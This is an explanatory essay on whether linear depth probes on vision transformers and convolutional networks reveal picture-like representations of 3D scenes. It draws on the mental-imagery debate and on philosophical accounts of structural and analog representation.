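# Do probes on vision networks reveal picture-like representations of three-dimensional scenes?

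## Vision networks, depth maps and probes

A vision network is a neural network that takes images as input or produces them, for example to sort photographs, find objects in street scenes or generate pictures. Many vision networks learn from flat images alone, without distance measurements from a laser scanner or a second camera. Researchers can still recover distances from the numbers inside these networks. They freeze a network's weights, feed it a photograph of a room and compute a weighted sum of its internal numbers for each small square of the photograph. The sums, displayed as shades of grey, form a recognisable depth map in which the near chair is dark and the far wall is pale.

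A well-known example is *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), a network built at Meta that learned from 142 million images without captions or depth measurements. It learned to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image and to infer suitable outputs for hidden squares. Neither task explicitly involves distance. A simple readout of the frozen network gave smooth depth estimates for rooms and streets, and believable ones even for paintings.

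Whether the network contained that picture before anyone displayed it depends partly on what the researchers supplied themselves. To identify their contribution, one has to know what the numbers are and how they become an image.

### From pixels to patch tokens

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel.

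Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, slide small windows of weights across the image and record the response at each position. Each convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids in which neighbouring cells correspond to neighbouring regions of the image. Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that early layers tend to respond to edges and deeper ones to more complex patterns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place this finding near the start of modern work on the insides of networks.

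*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The resulting vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of fixed length, called a patch token. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives HW/P² tokens. The network keeps one token per patch through all its layers and updates it at each. In each layer, self-attention lets every token draw on every other token, however far apart their patches are, and then a small network processes each token separately.

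The tokens form a list with no rows or columns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add a learned vector, the position embedding, to each token at the start so that the network can tell positions apart. Before training, these vectors carry no information about where a patch sits in the image, so with 16 patches to a row, the network has to learn from data that patch 17 lies directly below patch 1. The designers build in two-dimensional structure only when they cut up the image and when they stretch the position embeddings to fit images of another size. A convolutional network has a map-like layout by design, whatever its task, but a vision transformer does not. The significance of a spatial layout in a network's activations therefore depends on which kind of network it is.

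DINOv2 is a vision transformer that divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid of 14-pixel patches, giving 256 patch tokens. Microsoft's catalogue page for one version, *facebook dinov2 base imagenet1k 1 layer*, lists token lengths from 384 numbers in the smallest model to 1,536 in the largest, plus one "class token" that summarizes the whole image. In the version with 768 numbers per token, the patch tokens of a single layer contain 196,608 numbers, more than the image itself.

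### What one photograph leaves open

A depth map is an array that gives, for each image position, the distance from the viewpoint to the first surface along the line of sight. It includes the front of a chair but not the floor hidden behind it. Some datasets instead measure depth along the camera's central axis, so that a flat wall facing the camera has the same depth everywhere. A surface normal is the direction in which a small piece of surface faces. The normals of a tabletop point upwards, and those of a long corridor wall all point the same way even though the wall's depth grows from one end to the other.

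With two cameras and reliable matches between their images, geometry fixes the depth. A single image does not. In an idealised camera with focal length f, a point that lies X to the side, Y up and Z away lands on the image at

x = fX/Z, y = fY/Z.

Doubling X, Y and Z together leaves both fractions unchanged, so a room and a perfect half-size model of it give the same photograph from matching positions. The photograph also leaves more than scale undetermined. Each pixel fixes a line of sight, but geometry alone allows the surface to lie anywhere along it, so a street and a painted backdrop of the street can look identical.

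Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014), in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, trained a network directly on depth measurements. They noted that infinitely many scenes fit any image, but most are physically implausible, and a normal room is far likelier than a dollhouse. The remaining uncertainty is about moderate differences in the size of rooms and furniture. To measure its effect, they replaced the average (logarithmic) depth of each prediction with the true average and left everything else alone. The network's error fell from 0.28 to 0.22, about a fifth. They also proposed an error measure that doesn't depend on scale. For every pair of pixels i and j, it compares the predicted difference in log depth, log yᵢ − log yⱼ, with the true one. Multiplying the whole depth map by a constant changes none of these differences, so a network can score perfectly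 even if it gets the size of the room wrong.

Some newer methods use knowledge of the camera or of typical objects to estimate depth in metres, but according to *Any to Full* (2026), the scale ambiguity is still unsolved wherever reliable metric measurements are missing.

Relative depth is easier, because photographs are full of hints. *DepthCues* (2024), a set of tests for vision networks, covers six that people use:

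- elevation: on level ground, more distant things stand closer to the horizon;
- light and shadow: shading shows how a surface curves, and cast shadows show where an object rests;
- occlusion: the chair that hides part of the table is in front of it, though by how much remains open;
- perspective: the parallel edges of a road converge with distance;
- size: a car that covers only a few pixels is probably far away;
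- texture gradient: floor tiles look smaller and denser as the floor recedes.

These cues work because the world mostly contains level floors and cars of the usual size, not because they are laws of geometry. *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this is why learning can succeed at all, since a learner needs only the regularities of scenes that actually occur and can ignore the endless others that would fit the image. It also notes that people with sight in one eye judge near distances badly at first but often recover the skill by relying on such cues. For networks, however, this poses a problem because some regularities are very crude. In photographs of rooms, the bottom of the image is usually closer than the top, so a readout given only a patch's position, and nothing about its content, would already estimate depth better than a constant guess.

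### The linear probe

A probe is a small predictor trained to read a chosen property from the activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. Barez and colleagues trace the method's popularity to language research, above all between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for such things as syntactic categories and sentence length in the activations of language networks. For depth in a vision transformer, the simplest version is a linear probe:

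estimated depth = w·h + b

Here h is a patch token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each entry of h times the matching entry of w. If tokens had only three entries, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.6, 0.2, 1) and b = 1, the estimate would be 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, say in metres.

The researcher applies the same w and b to every token, so the probe returns a sequence of 256 numbers for the 256 tokens of a 224 by 224 image. The researcher knows which patch each token came from, and makes a picture by putting the first 16 numbers in the top row, the next 16 in the second row and so on, assigning a shade of grey to each value and perhaps smoothing the result. If the same 256 numbers were printed in a single column, they would contain the same estimates, but nobody would recognise a room.

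The values of w and b come from fitting the probe to measured depths. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) applies the plain formula to a vision transformer trained only to classify photographs. The transformer divides each image into 14 by 14 = 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and represents each patch as a token of 768 numbers. Sanghavi averaged the measured depths within each patch for 675 photographs of indoor scenes, then adjusted the probe until its estimates were as close as possible to these averages. This gave 132,300 pairs of token and depth for fitting 769 numbers (768 weights and one constant). Sanghavi tested the probe on a separate set of 654 photographs.

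A probe this simple makes it easier to tell whether the depth information comes from the network's features or from the probe's own computation. Everything in the activations comes from the pixels, so any depth information in the eighth layer was already in the photograph, and a large enough second network could extract it. Eigen and colleagues trained such a network on raw images. If a powerful probe finds depth in a frozen network, the probe may have computed it. A weighted sum is much less capable of this, since applied to the raw pixels of one patch, it could link depth to little more than brightness and colour. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) gives the same reason for using a single linear layer instead of a larger decoder, which is that the results then reflect the network's features and not the probe.

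Even so, the researcher contributes a good deal by using depth sensor measurements to choose which weighted sum of a token's 768 numbers to read as depth. There are infinitely many such sums, and nothing in the network marks one of them as depth.

Published readouts are often somewhat more complex than the formula. In their simplest setup, Oquab and colleagues join the class token to each patch token, interpolate between neighbouring tokens to get a finer grid, and use a linear layer to assign one of 256 depth intervals instead of returning a single number. These 256 intervals are unrelated to the 256 tokens. The researchers have to lay the tokens out in a grid before they can interpolate between neighbours.

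*DINOv3* (2025), which presents the successor to DINOv2, also uses a linear readout for depth, but it shows the tokens directly as colour images too. The method compresses each token to three numbers and treats these as red, green and blue. The signs of the numbers and their assignment to colours are arbitrary, so there are 8 × 6 = 48 possible versions. The researchers tried them all and published the one that looked most compelling. This is a reasonable way to make an illustration, but it shows that a striking image of a network's insides partly reflects the choices of the people who made it.

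A probe does not change the network, so it cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) repeats the standard warning that flexible probes can decode properties that a model does not use. Researchers use two other tools to study this question. An intervention changes an activation, for instance by removing from each token the component that the depth probe reads, and measures the effect on later layers or on the output. If changing the encoded depth shifts the output as a real change in depth would, that is evidence that the network relies on it. An attribution map is an array of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to an output, usually displayed as a heat map over the photograph. It also looks like a picture, but its scores relate the network's input to its output and need not match the layout of any internal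 state.

### Vehicle and content

The word "red" means the colour even when it is printed in black. Philosophers call the thing that represents, here the word, the vehicle, and what it represents, here the colour, the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, applies this distinction to neural networks. The vehicle is something inside the network, such as the activation of a unit or a direction among activations, and the content is something outside it, such as a dog's head or the presence of fur. The essay also shows how easily the two are confused. In the same well-known papers on neural networks, "feature" sometimes means a detector inside the network and sometimes the thing in the world that the detector responds to.

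It is easy to make the same mistake about depth. Suppose the content is that a chair stands two metres from the camera. The vehicle, if the probe has found one, is a pattern in a list of 768 numbers. The content alone does not determine what the vehicle is like. The numerals 2 and 4 can stand for two metres and four metres although neither numeral is longer than the other, whereas in a bar chart the bar for four metres is twice as long as the bar for two. Both numerals and bars can represent distance, and a network might use something like either of them or something different from both.

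The grey image on the researcher's screen is a further vehicle, which the researcher produced and which lies outside the network. It has rows, columns and shades. Whether the activations have anything of the kind is a separate matter, and a sentence like "the network has a depth map inside" can make any of four claims about them:

- Picture: parts of the internal state stand for parts of the scene, and distances between those parts stand for distances in the scene.
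- Structural correspondence: relations among internal states mirror relations among the things represented, whatever the layout.
- Marker: an internal state carries information about depth, whether or not it resembles depth in any way.
- Used state: an internal state affects what the network does next through what it encodes about depth.

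## What would make an internal state a picture

Psychologists argued for decades over whether people who imagine a scene have something like a picture in their heads, and they had to define what such a picture would be. The most explicit definition came from Stephen Kosslyn, who led the case for inner pictures. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, quotes it at length to attack it. By Kosslyn's definition, a representation is a depiction if each of its parts represents a part of the object and the distances among its parts correspond to those among the object's parts.

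Phrases and sentences fail this test. In an example that Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) borrow from the philosopher Ned Block, the rear of an imagined car represents the rear of the car, but "my" in the phrase "my car" represents no part of the car. A depiction also has to give a shape some size and orientation, which the word "chair" doesn't specify, and it shows the empty space between things as well as the things themselves.

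Kosslyn added that depictions get their meaning by resembling objects. Pylyshyn rejects this, since a photograph of John may look just like his twin without being a picture of the twin, and a photograph of John taken through a distorting lens is still of John. Resemblance can be dropped from the definition, but distances are needed to distinguish pictures from the many symbolic systems whose parts also match parts of the world. In a list of furniture, for example, each word stands for one item, but the spacing of the words doesn't show where the furniture stands.

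### Literal space and functional space

The distances in a pencil drawing are physical distances on the paper, but the distances in an image stored in a computer's memory need not match distances in the hardware. Suppose a program stores a picture of four rows and four columns in 16 memory slots, one row after another. Slots 4 and 5 are side by side in memory, although slot 4 holds the right end of the top row and slot 5 holds the left end of the row below. Slots 1 and 5 hold vertical neighbours. To move a figure down one row, the program copies the content of each slot four slots further on, so for this program slots 1 and 5 are adjacent. Kosslyn calls such an arrangement a functional space. Nearness in it depends on how processes get from one part to another, whatever the layout of the hardware.

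Pylyshyn objects that these neighbours exist only in our way of thinking about the array. Nothing about the 16 slots forces a program to visit slot 5 on the way from slot 1 to slot 9. A theorist who wants longer distances to take longer has to add a rule that the program passes through the slots in between. The same rule could be added to a set of sentences, so that a program going from the church to the beach first visits every place whose name is between theirs on a list. A real surface needs no such rule, because travel time is distance divided by speed. Pylyshyn concludes that a picture theory is explanatory only if it means a literal surface.

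In *The Imagery Debate* (1986), the philosopher Kim Sterelny accepts that the idea of depictions in the brain is intelligible, but argues that Kosslyn's model keeps it intelligible by sacrificing its power to explain.

### The dispute over mental images

Kosslyn's case for pictures in the mind, put together from the experiments and the later brain research, has four steps:

1. People take longer to answer from a mental image when the imagined distance or angle is larger.
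2. A description would not produce this pattern by itself. "The beach is 900 metres from the church" takes no longer to read than the same sentence with 100 metres.
3. The image therefore has an extent of its own, which mental processes have to cross.
4. The brain has a suitable surface for it in the early visual cortex, which is retinotopic: neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring places on the retina.

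The best-known timings come from a map of an imaginary island with seven objects, such as a hut, a tree and a rock, which gave 21 different distances between pairs. People learned to draw the map, then imagined it and focused on one object. When they heard the name of another, they scanned across to it and pressed a button on arrival. They took longer when the objects were farther apart. A control group also imagined the map but only had to decide whether the named object was on it, with or without using the image, and distance did not affect their response times. Kosslyn and colleagues take this to show that the image itself produces the delay, rather than a list of facts behind it.

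Pylyshyn thinks the people in the experiment produce the delay themselves. They know that looking across a larger stretch of a real map takes longer, and they act this out when asked to imagine it. Similarly, anyone who imagines a performance of the Minute Waltz should take about a minute, which reveals nothing about how imagination works. He calls such knowledge tacit because people use it without necessarily being able to state it. On this reading, the control group shows no delay because nobody asked them to scan, so the control does not distinguish between the two explanations.

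A better test keeps the image the same and changes what people think they should do with it. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed people a real map with a light at each place, where turning on one light turned off the previous one. The subjects then imagined the map and pressed a button whenever they could "see" the next light. The time between presses had no relation to the distance between the lights. In another experiment, people had to shift their focus to a second place on the imagined map and give the compass direction back to the first. Distance again had no effect. If the image were a surface that attention has to cross, longer distances should have taken more time in these tasks too.

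Kosslyn's model can accommodate these results. In his computer simulation, an image can either shift gradually or "blink", vanishing and reappearing in its new position, which takes the same time whatever the distance. Early results suggested that people scan faster by shifting over short distances and by blinking over long ones. That is a real prediction, but a model with both options can fit a delay that grows with distance as well as one that does not, so critics complain that it loses explanatory power. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2003), in *Mental imagery doesn't work like that*, reply that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation.

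In a 1971 study of mental rotation, Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional figures and asked whether the two objects were the same apart from their orientation. Response time increased linearly with the angle between them. Pylyshyn concedes that this effect is robust and that tacit knowledge probably does not account for it. He argues that people compute the new orientation in small steps because their working memory is limited, whatever format they store the figure in. He also points to two findings that the rotation of a rigid mental picture would not explain. The apparent speed of rotation depends on how complicated the figure is and on what people have to do with it afterwards, and people's eyes move back and forth between matching features.

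In the 2015 review *Mental Imagery*, Pearson, Naselaris, Kosslyn and colleagues report that imagining and seeing produce similar patterns of activity as early as the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. Other brain-imaging studies found no reliable activity there during imagery. Pylyshyn argues that even if all the reported findings were correct, they would not show that mental images are laid out on a picture-like surface. A map-like area can be active without its layout contributing anything to the answer. Kosslyn and colleagues described this possibility in 1979, comparing it to lights that flash on the outside of a computer while it adds.

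### The inner viewer

There is another objection to the idea of a "mind's eye" that inspects an image. A picture is useful only to someone who can see it, so the head would need a viewer inside it. That viewer would presumably need a picture inside its own head, and so on without end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* retells Daniel Dennett's example of a fool who mounts a television camera on his car and wires it to a small screen under the bonnet so that the engine can see where it is going. The car drives exactly as before, because the engine cannot see the screen.

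Kosslyn answers by replacing the viewer with a mechanism. In his simulation, the image is a pattern of filled cells in an array. A procedure called FIND locates a part of the image, such as the seat of a chair, by testing in sequence for arrangements of cells, for example a horizontal line that meets vertical ones. None of these steps requires a viewer. In a commentary published with the article, the psychologists Janice Keenan and Richard Olson replied that one could unplug the screen in Kosslyn's analogy and the rest of the system would carry on. This objection fits the analogy better than the program, because FIND searches the array and would find nothing without it. The regress therefore stops if some process depends on the layout of the picture, but an image that no process reads could be removed, like the screen, without affecting the rest of the system.

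### Hinton's alternative to arrays

In "Imagery without arrays", another commentary on the same article, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that a mental image is a structural description, meaning a network of nodes for objects and their parts, joined by labelled links that give their positions and orientations in three dimensions. Each object has its own frame of reference. Further numbers relate that frame to the viewer, which is why an image seems to have a viewpoint.

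He offered a test in which readers imagine two equilateral triangles of the same size, one upright and the other upside down, with the tip of the inverted one resting on the middle of the other's base, and then count the parallelograms. People often find the diamond in the centre but miss the two larger ones, which are much easier to find in a drawing. If the image were an array of points, people should be able to go over it again and group the lines differently. People can also easily imagine the triangles sliding apart vertically, but they find it hard to imagine the same figure as two parallelograms sliding apart sideways unless they thought of it as parallelograms from the start.

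Kosslyn's theory can explain some of the difficulty, because in it images fade quickly, which leaves little time to search them. But fading does not explain why changing how people divide the figure should make one movement easy and another hard. Hinton's theory allows for gradual rotation, because the numbers in a structural description can change smoothly, but he admitted that he could not say why gradual changes should be easier than sudden ones.

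### Whether the debate is over

Pearson and Kosslyn (2015), in *The heterogeneity of mental representation*, announce the end of the dispute in their subtitle. They argue that people can use depictive representations as well as language-like ones. This is a moderate claim, compatible with much of thought being language-like, and Kosslyn had been a party to the dispute since the 1970s.

Others have not accepted the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* estimates that most experts probably still hold some form of picture theory, but calls the view very controversial and cites many critics, some of whom doubt that internal representations cause the experience of imagery at all. In 2024 *Beyond self-report*, which tests imagery in sight, hearing and touch, still recorded the criticism that images may be a by-product of thought in an abstract format. Brain researchers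 also still disagree about what the early visual cortex contributes. The debate did settle that a claim of depiction has to include both a layout and processes that are affected by distances in that layout.

### Neighbours in a convolutional network

Psychologists have to infer these processes from button presses, but anyone with the code for an artificial network can inspect them directly, which removes much of the difficulty with functional space.

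In a convolutional network whose filters are three cells wide and three high, each cell in the next layer gets its value from the cell at the same position and its eight neighbours. Information can therefore travel only one cell per layer in any direction, and it takes at least ten layers to reach a cell ten columns away. Longer distances take more layers to cross, just as longer distances on the imagined island were supposed to take more time. Many networks shrink the grid along the way, which shortens the route but keeps neighbouring regions together. Scrambling the cells between two layers without changing the filters would destroy the lines and corners that the filters respond to, and therefore the output.

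Hinton remarked in 1979 that Kosslyn's simulation would have been better if each cell were a processor with access only to its neighbours. A convolutional layer is close to this design.

One could raise a version of Pylyshyn's objection even here. A programmer could list the nine inputs to each cell in a table and then store the cells in any order, and the network would compute the same thing. The table would then contain the geometry that the array used to supply. But this confirms that which cells count as near each other depends on how the network accesses them. In a convolutional network, that pattern of access is part of the computation, not something a theorist added afterwards to fit the data.

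### Shuffling the tokens of a transformer

A vision transformer has no such rule. For each token i, self-attention computes a weighted sum over all tokens j:

newᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from token j, and the weight aᵢⱼ depends on what tokens i and j contain. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If three tokens contribute the values 4, 10 and 1 with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 2 + 3 + 0.2 = 5.2, and it is still 5.2 if the computer stores the third token first. The small network that follows processes each token separately, so order does not matter there either. If X is the list of tokens, P a reshuffling of the list and f a layer, then

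f(PX) = P f(X).

Shuffling the tokens before the layer gives the same vectors as shuffling them after it, and the same holds for any stack of such layers. Randomly reordering a photograph's 256 patch tokens in the computer's memory and then running the rest of the network would give the same class token, apart from tiny rounding differences, and the same classification based on it.

Shuffling the tokens is harmless only if each token keeps its position code, the embedding that marks it as, say, patch 17 wherever the computer stores it. Cutting up the photograph and rearranging the pieces before the codes are added is different, because a piece of ceiling may then get the code for a piece of floor. Some newer transformers add position information during self-attention instead, but shuffling is also harmless in those models if each token's coordinates move with it.

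The rows and columns in which programmers usually arrange the tokens therefore don't themselves affect the computation. If a transformer has a functional space, it lies in the weights aᵢⱼ, that is, in how much tokens from neighbouring patches affect each other compared with tokens from distant ones. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in the early layers of their original vision transformers, some of the parallel units of self-attention drew mostly on nearby patches, while others drew on most of the image. The learned position embeddings were also more similar for patches that were close together. So training made these networks sensitive to how near patches are to each other, to a degree that varies from unit to unit.

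The grey picture that a depth probe yields shows none of this, because the researcher lays that picture out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a comparison that applies here, though it was originally about the experience of imagery. A box displays a crude image of a rabbit on its surface. The rabbit looks the same whether the box contains a slide projector or a computer that uses zeros and ones to turn points on the surface black or grey.

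### The image plane and the third dimension

Under a generous reading of the definition, almost any vision network that keeps a grid represents the image plane in a picture-like way. Each cell or token stands for one patch of the photograph, and the number of steps between two grid positions corresponds to the distance between the patches. Even a blank wall has its own tokens, as Kosslyn's point about empty space requires. But a network with random weights also has these properties, so finding them in a trained network is not evidence of anything it has learned.

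These distances are also measured across the photograph, and they can differ greatly from distances in the room. A camera with a focal length of 200 pixels projects a sideways distance X at depth Z to x = 200X/Z pixels. Two cups half a metre apart on a table one metre away are therefore 100 pixels apart in the image, or about seven patches of 14 pixels. On a shelf seven metres away, two cups with the same spacing are only about 14 pixels apart, or one patch. Adjacent tokens can also cover surfaces that are far apart in the room. At the edge of a near chair, one token covers the chair at two metres and the next covers the wall at six, four metres further away.

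A depth map adds the missing information as a value at each location, so two neighbouring cells can hold 2 and 6 and still be neighbours. Similarly, a hiking map uses distances on the paper to stand for horizontal distances, but gives the height of a summit as a printed number. A plaster model of the same mountains depicts height as well, because its summits are further from the base than its valleys. To depict depth in Kosslyn's sense, a network would need something like the plaster model, such as a three-dimensional array in which empty cells separate the chair from the wall and a process that works from cell to cell needs extra steps to cross the gap. A probe that reads 2 from one token and 6 from its neighbour is no evidence of such an array. The larger number may still correspond to the larger distance, but that doesn't require depth to be laid out spatially. David Marr's 2½-D sketch,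 a description of the depth and orientation of visible surfaces, also needs only values attached to locations.

Depth was a problem for the psychologists too. Hinton pointed out that people rotate Shepard and Metzler's figures in depth as easily as in the plane of the page, and he doubted that Kosslyn's approach could be extended to do the same. A program can rotate a pattern stored in a flat array within its plane by moving the points. Rotating it in depth also requires the distance to each point, and the array doesn't contain the surfaces that come into view as the figure turns.

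## Structural correspondence without a picture

Many sea charts show depth by colour, with darker blue for deeper water. No distance on the paper stands for depth, so these charts don't depict depth in Kosslyn's sense, but the colours still preserve the order of the depths. The philosopher Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, uses such charts to show that the relations on the two sides can differ in kind, since "deeper than" in the sea corresponds to "darker than" on the paper. The grey depth maps that researchers make with probes represent depth in the same way.

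Philosophers call such a pattern a structural correspondence. Suppose a mapping f assigns an internal state to every scene state, R is a relation among scene states, and R* is a relation among internal states. The mapping preserves R if, for any scene states a and b,

if a R b, then f(a) R* f(b).

On the chart, f assigns a shade to each depth, R is "deeper than" and R* is "darker than".

As it stands, this condition is too easy to meet. If R* is "is on the same sheet as", it holds between any two shades, so it holds whenever one depth is greater than another but doesn't show which is greater. A reader of the chart needs to infer in the other direction, from a darker shade to a greater depth. Facchin's definition in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, adapted from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, includes this direction. It requires that parts of the vehicle pair off one-to-one with parts of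 the thing it represents, and that whenever a certain relation holds between two parts of the vehicle, a corresponding relation holds between their partners. The relation has to stay the same throughout, so a map that used spacing for the distances between some cities and dot colour for the distances between others would not qualify.

### A map, a thermometer and a circle

A street map uses spatial relations on paper to represent spatial relations on the ground. At a scale of 1:25,000, four centimetres on the map represent one kilometre on the ground. Places further north are further up the sheet.

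Maley's *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* describes a thermometer that covers 0 to 100 °C with a column whose height represents temperature and rises in steps of one centimetre. The column has 101 possible heights for infinitely many temperatures, so the mapping cannot be one-to-one. Maley therefore requires only a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure but may map several items to the same one. If m gives the height for each temperature, then t₁ ≤ t₂ implies m(t₁) ≤ m(t₂). A rise from 20.2 to 20.4 °C may not move the column, but a taller column always means a higher temperature.

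The direction in which a camera points needs a different structure. Written in degrees, 350 and 10 look far apart, although the camera has to turn only 20 degrees to get from one to the other. A better code gives each direction θ two numbers,

f(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ),

which are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. Two directions that differ by an angle Δ then lie 2 sin(Δ/2) apart. For 350 and 10 degrees the distance is about 0.35, and for opposite directions it is 2, the largest possible. The two numbers might be the 40th and the 612th entries of an activation. Nothing in the computer's memory is round, and neither number stands for a part of the direction, yet nearby directions have nearby codes.

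### Second-order resemblance

A paint sample resembles a wall by having the same colour. This sharing of a property is called first-order resemblance. The liquid in a thermometer also resembles the room in this way, because it is about as warm as the room, but so is everything else in the room. People read the temperature from the height of the liquid, a property that temperatures don't have.

Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that mental representations need only a second-order resemblance to things. The representation of a square doesn't have to be square, but it should be more like the representation of a rectangle than like that of a green flash. They asked people to compare the shapes of 15 American states, first from the names alone and then from drawn outlines. People ordered the 105 pairs by similarity in much the same way both times. This result is compatible with pictures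 in the head, but also with any other format that represents similar shapes in similar ways.

Researchers can make the same comparison inside a network, using distances between activations instead of people's judgements. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes how Abdou and colleagues gave language models colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" and compared the resulting activations with the colours' positions in a standard three-dimensional colour space. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant, although no state of the models was itself coloured.

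### Equivariance

Machine-learning researchers study a related property under the name of equivariance. A function f is equivariant if a change g to its input always produces a matching change g' in its output:

f(g·x) = g'·f(x).

The formula for shuffled tokens, f(PX) = P f(X), is one case, in which g and g' are both the reshuffling P. A convolutional layer is another, because shifting the photograph shifts the grid of responses, apart from effects at the edges.

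For the camera, let g be a turn by an angle α. The matching change g' rotates the point (x, y) to

(x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α).

A turn of 90 degrees takes (x, y) to (−y, x), so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). Because the same rule applies to every starting direction, equivariance is a structural correspondence between changes. If turning one direction by α gives a second direction, then rotating the first direction's code by α gives the second's code. A vision network would have to achieve this from photographs, which is harder because a turning camera brings new surfaces into view that can't be computed from the old photograph.

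The equation can also hold trivially. If a network's output does not depend on the position of a cat, then f(g·x) = f(x) for every shift g, and g' is the transformation that changes nothing. Researchers call this invariance, and it means the output contains no information about the cat's position.

### Analog and iconic representation

Maley argues that structural representation is just analog representation, in which magnitudes represent magnitudes. The column of liquid in a thermometer grows as the temperature rises, whereas a digital display going from 14 to 15 replaces one pattern of digits with another that is no larger. An analog representation can also change in steps, as the ticking second hand of a watch does.

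On this account, a grey photograph preserves two structures. Points further left in the image are further left on the paper, and brighter points are lighter on the paper. A depth map does the same, with distance in place of brightness. In a vision network, the designers supply the positions when they divide up the image, but any magnitude that increases with depth must come from training.

Philosophers often call photographs and maps iconic, because each part of the representation stands for a part of what it represents. Maley treats iconic representations as analog ones with several dimensions. Kosslyn's depictions are iconic too, and he also requires that distances within the representation stand for distances in what it represents. The circle of camera directions fits Maley's definition less neatly, because he requires magnitudes that run in order from less to greater, and no compass direction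 is greater than all the others. The circle fits if we take the angles between directions as the magnitudes.

### Four things under one name

Facchin thinks philosophers misunderstand each other because they use "structural representation" for four different things. The last column of the table extends his distinction to vision networks.

| Kind | What mirrors the world | Everyday example | Possible case in a vision network |
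|---|---|---|---|
| Structural map | The parts of a single state | A map of Europe | All the tokens of one photograph, if a magnitude in each rises with the depth of its patch |
| Structural space | The range of states something can be in | The possible heights of a thermometer column | One direction in a token's activation, along which values rise with depth |
| Structural simulation | The steps from one computational state to the next | A shop's program that subtracts sales from stock | A network that updates its state as the camera moves |
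| Structural dynamics | The order and timing of states | A garage-door sensor that switches on when something is in the way | Activations that change when an object enters a film |

If a probe finds a direction along which values rise with depth, it has found, at most, a structural space. Each token occupies only one point in that space at a time, just as a thermometer shows only one temperature. But the 256 tokens of a photograph exist at the same time, so together they could form a structural map. To support this stronger claim, a researcher has to examine the pattern across tokens within single images.

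Maley doubts that the differences are fundamental. An array of thermometers spread over a country makes a weather map, and he finds it strange to count one thermometer as many vehicles but the whole array as one. He also objects that nearly every computer program would qualify as a structural simulation, since programs usually represent something, and what they represent usually has some structure. His objection about simulations is strong. But even if maps and thermometers are the same general kind of representation, evidence for a structural space is not by itself evidence for a structural map.

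### What the correspondence explains

Some philosophers doubt that explanations of behaviour need inner representations. According to Artiga (2024), the notion of structural representation is supposed to address this doubt by picking out processes that are hard to explain without representations.

Its defenders argue first that it supports inference. Someone with a map can measure a route that nobody has walked, because the relations between points on the map match those on the ground. Robert Cummins described in 1989 how a computation can do something similar. In Facchin's retelling, a program subtracts the number of items sold from the number in stock, and the result matches the number left on the shelves without anyone counting them. A list of arbitrary codes, such as 7 for the chair and 3 for the table, doesn't support such inferences without further facts.

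O'Brien and Opie want to explain how the content of a representation can affect behaviour. If a state represents by means of its structure, physical processes can respond to the same structure that gives it its content. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski develop this into the claim that structural similarity can itself cause success. Improving the match between a map and the terrain helps travellers succeed more often, while worsening it causes more of them to get lost. By the usual standard for causes in experiments, the similarity is therefore a cause of their success.

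The same idea explains how a representation can be wrong. A map that puts Rome north of Paris has a specific error, and a traveller who keeps getting lost while using it has reason to suspect one. Gładziejewski's own definition has four conditions: the vehicle is structurally similar to its target, the similarity guides action, it can do so when the target is absent, and the user can detect mistakes. Facchin illustrates the third with a map of Tokyo that someone in Buenos Aires uses to plan a trip. A network that only processes the photograph it has just received has little opportunity to use a representation this way, whereas one that generates a picture of a room from a caption might have more.

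### Correspondences are cheap

Bertrand Russell had argued that physics reveals only the structure of the world. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that any collection of things can have any structure, as long as it has enough members.

Suppose a chair, a table, a lamp and a wall stand at four different distances from a camera. "Farther than" then holds for six ordered pairs of them. We can assign a different coin to each object and define a relation R* that holds for exactly the six matching pairs of coins, so that the coins under R* have the same structure as the objects under "farther than". Such a relation always exists, because a relation in the mathematical sense is just a set of ordered pairs. Four coins form 16 ordered pairs, counting each coin paired with itself, and any subset of these is a relation, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations to choose from.

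Maley rules out this trick by allowing only natural relations, meaning the order that magnitudes already have. He imagines a scrambled thermometer that shows 0 °C as 12 cm, 1 °C as 44 cm and 2 °C as 5 cm. It would still preserve structure under an invented ordering of the heights, but it would not be analog, because its heights do not rise with temperature. This restriction excludes the coins, but Maley concedes that even natural correspondences are fairly easy to find. The Tesla statue, for example, warms and cools with the room without representing anything.

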